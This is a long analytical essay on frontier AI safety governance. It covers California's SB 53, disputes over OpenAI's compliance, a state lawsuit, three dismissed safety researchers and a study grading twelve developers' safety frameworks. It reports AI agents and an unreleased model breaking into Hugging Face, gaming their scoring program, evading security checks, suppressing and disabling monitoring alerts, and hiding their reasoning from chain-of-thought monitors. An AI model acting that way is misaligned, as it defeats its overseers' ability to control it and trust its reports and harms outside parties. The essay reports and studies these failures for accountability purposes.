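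An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and gave the delayed pretraining as an example. Neither company disputed in these replies that it has models its own employees consider unsafe to release.

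One proposal is for companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell only limited products based on them, for example in science or mathematics. This would make it harder for criminals to misuse a model, but it would do less to stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes, as the unreleased research model did in the Hugging Face attack. Employees would also keep using the strongest models every day, perhaps to build their successors, without the outside testing and system card that usually come with a launch.

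## California's SB 53: when a developer's own rules become binding

Since 1 January 2026, a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework can also be breaking California law. Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them choose most of the content. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, making California the first American state with a law specifically about frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the earlier cases, a company that ignored or rewrote its safety rules answered mainly to its board, staff and customers. The state's attorney general can now sue a developer for breaking its own rules, but only the rules it has kept in its framework.

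### The duty to write a framework and follow it

The main duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations and whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The central provision, reproduced in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and internal governance. It must also explain how the developer reviews the evidence before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally", and how the developer manages the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company.

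The law sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects. Alder's cyber threshold, for example, is a 20% success rate in simulated break-ins, but a threshold of 80% would also satisfy the law.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the full act, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user (a failure of corrigibility).

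When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. This summary can appear in a system card. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, but statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

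If Alder were large enough for the law to apply, it would break the law as well as its own rule by launching on 17 March without its monitoring system. But the law lets Alder change the rule. Suppose Alder decided on 14 March that its threshold referred only to "defended" networks. The law would give it 30 days, until 13 April, to publish the new text and a justification, and imposes no waiting period. The attorney general could argue that the published version still applied on launch day, and Alder would have to defend the change in public, but neither would necessarily stop the launch.

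### Incidents, employees and penalties

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
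- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Probably only the fourth kind of incident on this list could apply to the Hugging Face attack, because no published account mentions an injury and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The agents did evade automated security checks at OpenAI, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception of its own staff. But the agents were mainly trying to fool the program that scored them, and OpenAI could dispute whether this raised the risk of a catastrophe. The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because the act exempts these reports from California's public records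 law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year.

The act also protects "covered employees", whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, or punish them for doing so, if they have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that the act has been breached. If an employee shows in court that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

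Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made a report each month on the investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Alder's testers would qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protection. Most of its other engineers would have to rely on an older law that protects employees who report legal violations. The new protection does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside researchers.

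Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million per violation. The act has no rule for counting violations. At the average rate pledged for OpenAI's Stargate project, $1 million is less than five minutes of spending. A fine of this size is unlikely to change a decision about an important launch, though a public lawsuit might.

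### The first complaint

The law had been in force for less than six weeks when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released the previous week. It was the first model OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework required safeguards against a misaligned model, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

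OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it combined a High cyber rating with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the system card published with the model.

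OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, since a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to undermine its monitors. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project noted that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

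The timing further weakens OpenAI's defence. If a developer first publishes its interpretation of a rule alongside the model that benefits from it, outsiders can't tell whether it had always read the rule that way. OpenAI could easily have clarified the text before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no court has decided which reading was correct.

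### The missing risk tiers

On 28 May, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI describes it as both the framework that California law requires and a public summary of the one it keeps under the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI also kept the Preparedness Framework, the basis of the February complaint.

The new document covers four categories of risk. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a tier from one to three in every category. The document itself is less definite and has no numbered tiers for harmful manipulation.

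| Category | Tiers in the May framework | Nearest Preparedness Framework rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Tier 2 resembles High, tier 3 resembles Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three, mostly about biological and chemical threats | Tier 2 resembles High, tier 3 resembles Critical |
| Harmful manipulation | None yet | None |
| Loss of control | Three, partly "exploratory" | Only self-improvement overlaps |

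In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times by releasing the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without applying these tiers. Forlini found no mention of the tiers in the three system cards, and no section corresponding to any of the four categories. OpenAI had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework.

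The omission matters little for cyber offence. OpenAI rated Astra Critical and defines Critical almost the same way as tier 3, so readers can infer the missing tier number. They can't do this for loss of control, which has no such rating. OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which makes it the part of the document closest to corrigibility.

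Publishing a decision on Astra's tier would have shown how OpenAI's staff weighed mixed evidence on how well the model can disguise its reasoning. A tier 1 model can complete complicated tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only when testers prompt it heavily. A tier 2 model works about as well as an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. Given the mixed evidence, the staff could reasonably have disagreed about which tier applied.

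The framework's wording gives OpenAI several defences. OpenAI says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and promises to publish "details" of its assessments, but it does not expressly promise to publish the tier. It may put these details in system cards or "other reporting". Astra's system card includes results on monitorability and misbehaviour, which OpenAI could describe as details of a loss-of-control assessment.

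The Midas Project's case is therefore stronger on the assessment than on the missing numbers. OpenAI writes in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and the statute requires it to summarise the results of such assessments when it releases a model. OpenAI should have published a recognisable summary of its estimate for Astra, unless it made no estimate, in which case it did not do what its framework describes.

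OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and pointed to the findings in its system cards and frameworks. It said the new framework sets out how its existing practices meet legal requirements. This account supports the view that OpenAI never intended a second set of ratings, but leaves unclear where readers can find the loss-of-control assessment.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argues that compliance should be easy because companies choose the rules themselves. OpenAI could have published a tier with a sentence of explanation, or said it could not yet assign one. Either would have been much easier than delaying Astra.

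### California sues under older laws

California did sue OpenAI on 16 November, but apparently not over the missing tiers. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on the company in late September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models.

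IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning that its conduct endangered a considerable number of people. Press accounts of the suit mention no separate claim under SB 53.

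The complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these cases were not necessarily attacks on outsiders. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. In his view, the Hugging Face attack was a predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety.

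The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed reports. He objected that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. Anthropic's break-ins support that objection, but they don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

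The older laws may suit this case better because SB 53 provides for fines, while Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities he named, the total would be only $400,000, and an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more.

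The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI promised, so a loosely worded framework is no defence against it. In the Unfair Competition claim, by contrast, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety. No court has ruled on either claim.

### Why enforceable rules may become vaguer

A law that holds developers to their own rules can favour those that promise least. Suppose Alder replaces its 20% threshold with "a level that our experts consider significant". Thirteen break-ins in 50 attempts would have been enough to prove that Alder had crossed the old threshold, but under the new wording the attorney general would have to show that Alder's experts had considered the result significant. The change would reduce Alder's legal risk even if its model and safeguards stayed the same.

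The May framework partly supports this concern. Under it, OpenAI uses tiers where practicable, tailors its safeguards "as appropriate" and "may" consult outside experts. Forlini reports that each tier commits the company to particular safeguards, but the framework doesn't assign safeguards to tiers. OpenAI's firmest promise in the framework is that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

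The February dispute also showed how a company can use ambiguity in its defence. OpenAI announced its 30-minute rule for serious alerts in an August post, not in the May framework. If OpenAI leaves such rules out of its next legal framework, the omission would be better evidence of the incentive than anything it has published so far.

But much of this vagueness predates the law. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the bill, Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework already required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" risk. Anthropic loosened its policy twice that spring. It dropped its pause pledge eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it blamed competition, which it would have faced even without the law.

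The same revision introduced Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company has since admitted serious failures. A developer can thus make vaguer commitments while disclosing more about its past conduct. SB 53 may encourage this combination, since it requires disclosure but lets each company set its own safety standard. Two developers are too few to show that the law caused the change.

The law also made it harder for developers to say nothing about a risk. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set no threshold for resisting shutdown, whereas the May framework has tentative tiers for loss of control. OpenAI wrote the tiers for both California and the EU, so SB 53 is only partly responsible for them. Without them, the Midas Project would have had nothing definite to ask about.

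Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked for California's requirements to go beyond reporting. A common minimum standard would reduce the advantage of writing a vague framework, because a developer could no longer lower its legal risk by promising less than its rivals.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's law by requiring audits from 2028. An auditor could have asked OpenAI for its loss-of-control assessment of the GPT-5.6 preview, and might have caught the omission before OpenAI released two more models. Auditors will still struggle to apply phrases such as "where appropriate and practicable". The Institute for Security and Technology, reviewing a policy proposal by OpenAI, warns that the field does not yet have certified assessors or agreed ways to measure loss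 of control. Developing both will take several years, so the first auditors in Illinois may not be able to judge the most difficult questions.

The EU already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay, under Article 55 of the AI Act. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins once a company places a model on the market, so it may not cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which was never for sale. A few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, so OpenAI might have had to report their part in the attack if Sol was already on the European market.

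California's reporting duty has no such condition. It applies to any model trained with enough computing power, and the official reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. But California's definition of an incident leaves out many attacks that injure nobody. A developer could therefore lose control of an unreleased model that then breaks into another company's systems, and plausibly argue under both laws that it had nothing to report.

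## The dismissed OpenAI researchers: can reviewers speak to outsiders?

When no law requires a developer to report a failure, outsiders usually learn of it from employees, or from assessors whom employees have helped. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, two of whom worked closely with outside safety organisations. The company said all three had mishandled sensitive information. They deny it and say their former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders.

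### The leak inquiry

All three had helped write the 2025 position paper on protecting a model's chain of thought. At OpenAI, Korbak studied why Astra had become harder to monitor, and he was METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment. Wang co-led the work on safety cases.

The dispute began with a proposal about model design. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research drafted a plan for companies to avoid designs that let a model reason for longer without writing its steps down. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel, and by August he and others at the company had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member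 and a senior executive, and that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it before he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including these three, whom they asked to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set the messaging app Signal to delete their chats with an outside researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

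A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. They say the company never explained in writing what information they had mishandled.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
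| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, consulted his managers and understood that senior staff supported the work |
| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, preserve monitorability and protect open discussion between its researchers and other safety organisations. They also asked it to state clearly how employees may work with those organisations.

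OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. It said an investigation had found that the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in their letter. OpenAI also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

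### Agreed and disputed facts

Neither side disputes that OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR, or that he used both Signal and the company's own system to contact Greenblatt, whom METR had hired for the investigation. They also don't dispute that Wang still had access to the executive's email. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

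OpenAI and the three dismissed researchers disagree about whether any of the researchers passed on confidential information, whether the rules were clear at the time, and why the company dismissed them. Korbak believes it was because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni wrote that they lost their jobs for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interest of OpenAI as a corporation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. No published document confirms either belief about OpenAI's motives.

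OpenAI's account has its own gaps. In its first statement, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the company accused the researchers of breaking policies on "accessing and handling" information, but the statement of 9 October mentioned only handling. The spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, so it is unclear what she did wrong. OpenAI has also claimed to have found a "pattern of misconduct" without describing it, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

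The deleted messages weaken both sides' cases, because OpenAI cannot check what its staff told the person it suspected and the researchers cannot prove that they told him nothing secret. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they are for someone worried about hackers.

OpenAI has not published a dated copy of the policy that governed contact with METR in August, which would settle part of the argument. If the policy clearly prohibited outside messaging apps, Korbak broke a rule he should have known. If OpenAI was still drafting it, the company can hardly call it clear. By late November there was no public sign that the three had sued or that anyone independent had examined the dismissals.

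One of their fears was that OpenAI might use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. That has not happened, at least not completely, since OpenAI chose METR in November as one of four outside assessors.

### Silence agreements and a broken pledge

Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

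Aschenbrenner had worked on the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said his team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI closed the team the same week and moved its work into other research groups, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Fortune later reported that the team had never received the promised share.

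The pledge was hard to check because it had more than one reading. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 1,000 four years later. Under the original wording, it had to give the team 20 units in total. Many people thought it had promised a fifth of all its computing power, which would be 200 units by the end of the four years. Later in 2024, The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that Altman had reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% for safety measures. That version was no longer tied to any one team, so OpenAI could count computing power it used on product safeguards.

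Only people inside the company could see how much the team received, and OpenAI gave them a strong reason not to talk about it after they left. Since at least 2019, it had required departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. An employee with $2 million in vested shares would have risked losing them all by saying publicly that a safety team had not received its computers.

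Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. His account helped the journalist Kelsey Piper reveal the practice in Vox in May 2024. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the clause. The company removed it that month, along with the requirement to stay silent. The essayist gwern claims that as of July 2025 OpenAI could still forbid former employees to sell their shares, but gives no proof in that passage. Such a power would put similar pressure on them.

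Ending the agreements helped former employees, but current employees can still lose their salary and unvested shares. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators pointed out that OpenAI requires its suppliers to protect staff who report problems, and asked whether OpenAI protects its own staff in the same way.

### Why an assessor needs someone inside

Outside assessors can only ask for records they know about. Suppose an assessor visits Alder, the invented developer, and requests its latest cyber test. Alder hands over a report showing 6 break-ins in 50 attempts, or 12%, which is below its limit of 20%. A tester at Alder knows that the agent had poor tools and that a second run with better ones produced 13 break-ins. She only needs to tell the assessor to ask for the second run, and doing so would reveal nothing useful to a competitor. But if Alder treats all internal information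 as confidential, she needs permission from a manager who wants to launch the model.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same point in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said employees "help you find your blind spots". Korbak had this role during METR's investigation, and his duties conflicted. He represented OpenAI, where Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property away from outside groups. But METR also relied on him to explain what it was looking at, and he argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access.

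OpenAI's concern about secrets is reasonable. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. An idea for a new model design may fit in one sentence, and the company cannot take it back once someone has heard it.

The conflict is hardest to resolve when the secret is the safety problem. For example, a design that lets a model do more reasoning internally could be very valuable to competitors, but an assessor needs to know about it to judge whether reading the chain of thought still works.

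The two companies now handle these conversations differently. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architecture. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research names the employees with whom Apollo's staff may talk freely. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

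*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) reports that Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company under investigation should not have the final say over so much of the investigation. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection does not depend on the lawsuit.

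Anthropic's approach is easier on a nervous employee, who can check a list instead of asking a manager. At OpenAI, employees who are not on the approved list must make themselves known to the company before saying anything important. But Anthropic's exception for architecture would also have restricted conversations about the designs that worried Balesni.

### What a fair rule would specify

A fair rule would have to protect real secrets without leaving employees to guess what they may say. It would need to cover at least these points:

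- **Subjects.** The company lists what staff may not discuss, and they may discuss anything else that bears on the assessment. If a listed secret affects safety, they can take it to the board's safety committee or to a named assessor whom a confidentiality agreement covers.
- **Channels.** The company provides a messaging system for these conversations and keeps the records. Managers whose projects are under review cannot read them.
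- **Doubtful cases.** Someone outside the launch team gives a written answer within a fixed time, perhaps two working days. If no answer comes, the assessor may report the question as unanswered.
- **Mistakes.** The company does not punish an employee who accidentally reveals or opens something and reports it promptly.
- **Dismissal.** The employee receives the specific accusation in writing and can answer it before a reviewer who does not report to the managers involved. The assessor learns that the contact has gone and can ask for another.

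Such a rule would probably have prevented the argument over Signal, because Korbak would have had an approved channel from the start. Balesni would have had a written approval or refusal of his proposal. Wang's case had little to do with outsiders, so she would have benefited mainly from the last two points.

A drawback of the rule is that a permanent record could frighten off the employees with the worst news, so they would also need an anonymous route. Current and former employees of frontier AI companies asked for one in their 2024 *Right to Warn* letter, which VentureBeat printed. California requires an anonymous channel, but it does not reach outside assessors.

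Parts of the rule already exist. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that, under its agreement with OpenAI, the research group can take disputes over access or redactions to the board's Safety and Security Committee and will give the committee its complete findings. But these rights belong to the assessor and do not protect an employee whom OpenAI suspects of disclosing too much.

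A company can also misuse a detailed rule to get rid of a troublesome reviewer, because a rule with more provisions is easier to break. Written reasons and an independent reviewer would make this harder, but managers would still have to want the rule to work.

### Robinson's argument about culture

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned at about the same time as the dismissals. In his Atlantic essay, which thezvi quotes at length, he argues that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture.

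He describes a company of "extreme confidence" and "perpetual sprints", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. As far as he knows, in three and a half years there he never met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. He wants AI companies to use that expertise. He also wants new science, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, to ensure that models will make safe choices when nobody is watching.

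His two proposals address different problems. An engineer from a nuclear plant would probably have insisted on testing the automatic stop that failed in September. But no other industry knows how to verify the intentions of a system that may recognise when it is being tested. That is why Robinson told the journalist Ezra Klein that alignment is a problem of science, not engineering.

Culture matters because the framework he drafted leaves people to decide which safeguards are sufficient, and a team that expects trouble will ask for more evidence than one hurrying to the next launch.

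American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a programme run by NASA, and the regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation that a pilot reports promptly. The authorities therefore learn about near misses they would otherwise never hear of. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. But its employees know that Wang reported an error within minutes and later lost her job, and they have heard no public explanation showing that the two events were unrelated.

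Hiring experts from older industries would not be enough. Morton Thiokol's engineers knew enough to advise against launching Challenger but lacked the power to stop it.

Robinson's former colleague Joshua Achiam accepted the criticism while still working at OpenAI. He called its core "substantial and correct" and said that practices suited to the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. OpenAI's official reply was more defensive. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes a spokesperson saying the company holds models back when it needs to slow down. The claim has some support, since OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier. But Robinson's complaint is that OpenAI repairs its safeguards after they fail, and a pause that follows a failure is consistent with that.

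Others argued over "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems gradually and learning from the results. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted having helped to popularise it. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon called it "a massive success" and replied that if further scaling is now too dangerous, the company will have learned this by releasing models. Brundage answered that he objected only to releasing models with flaws the company already knows about, when doing so speeds up launches but teaches people little. OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 falls between the two positions, since its testers were uneasy before the release but had not identified the flaw.

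The blogger thezvi thinks Robinson asks for too little. He says the culture Robinson describes would have suited the AI systems of six months earlier, but established safety engineering will not be enough for systems smarter than their supervisors. He also argues that people determined to get around a rule will always find a way. If he is right, a fair rule on talking to outsiders would help mainly at companies whose managers already want to hear bad news.

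## Twelve developers compared, and outside review of internal checks

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about their safety checks than most competitors do, so their cases can't show what is normal in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published rules of twelve developers and found that few had promised an independent check on management's decisions. Since the incidents of 2026, the largest developers have agreed to let outsiders examine their internal checks. But the developers still choose most of these reviewers and decide much of what to show them.

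### How the study graded the frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Twelve had done so when SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, carried out the study. Six others that had made the promise, including Mistral AI of France, had not. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework, so even the lowest scorer in the study had done more than some large rivals.

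Stelling and colleagues took 65 criteria from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the practice, and 100% if it described the practice to an exemplary standard. The wording "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". The criteria form four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. Anthropic's group scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% average 34%, the highest overall score.

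The less familiar names in the table are G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi; Naver, a South Korean internet company; Cohere, a Canadian developer; and Magic, an American start-up.

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% | 90% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% | 10% or less |
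| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 0% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% | 10% or less |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 0% | 90% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 0% | 10% or less |

The median overall score was only 18%, partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard, which they accept a young industry will not meet soon. But a developer that copied the best existing rule on every criterion would score 54%. On governance alone, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. AI developers would not need to invent risk committees and auditors, which banks and airlines have had for decades. On risk analysis, the same developer would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to analyse the risks of frontier AI well.

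### Many rules for deciding, few for challenging the decision

Ten of the twelve developers scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether a model may go ahead, but they were much vaguer about who could object. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, but most of the others had no comparable body. Eight scored 0% on whether they have a senior executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, scored more than 25%.

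Seven of the twelve developers scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft had the highest score, 50%, because its framework falls under the company's "independent internal audit". The wording leaves open whether the auditors would examine the dangers of AI or only check that staff had followed procedure. G42's internal auditors verify compliance with its policy, but this doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

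Promises of external audit were more common. G42 scored 90% for committing to an annual audit, and Anthropic 75% for a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its procedures. OpenAI received 50%, mostly for outside tests of its security and safeguards. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. That doesn't prove favouritism, and the researchers published the quotations behind every score, but the connection is relevant to G42's place ahead of Google DeepMind, a much larger company.

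Measures against loss of control, the danger closest to a failure of corrigibility, had a median score of 6% because developers mostly described research they hoped to do. All twelve developers scored 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, the same issue OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a year later.

### A grade for promises

The study grades what companies wrote, and several high scores fit poorly with what happened. OpenAI's 90% for board oversight reflects the board's formal power to reverse a decision, but not the events of November 2023, when the directors dismissed the chief executive and failed to keep him out. Anthropic scored well for reducing risks in the same months that its weapons filters were off for contractors. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A developer with careful staff and a weak policy document can score below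 one with a good document that nobody follows, and an outsider can't tell the two apart without an audit.

The method also gives more credit for having a rule than for the rule's quality. A threshold too high to be useful could score the same as a strict one, as long as both were measurable. Of the 65 top scores, 16 went to companies outside the five that the study treats as leading in capability. The leaders may be able to learn from these companies, but these companies may also find it easier to make ambitious promises because their models are less likely to require them to act on those promises.

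Some frameworks changed during or after the study. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It also let the company justify a deployment by comparing the added risk with that from competitors' models, much as OpenAI's clause about rivals does. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers certain documents. Neither company gave a clear reason for these changes, and both lost marks.

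Anthropic's 34% score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which predates its decision to drop the pause pledge. OpenAI's 33% score is from before it introduced safety reviews between research, internal use and release. The scores are therefore better evidence of what developers were willing to promise in 2025 than of the rules they follow now.

### What companies did

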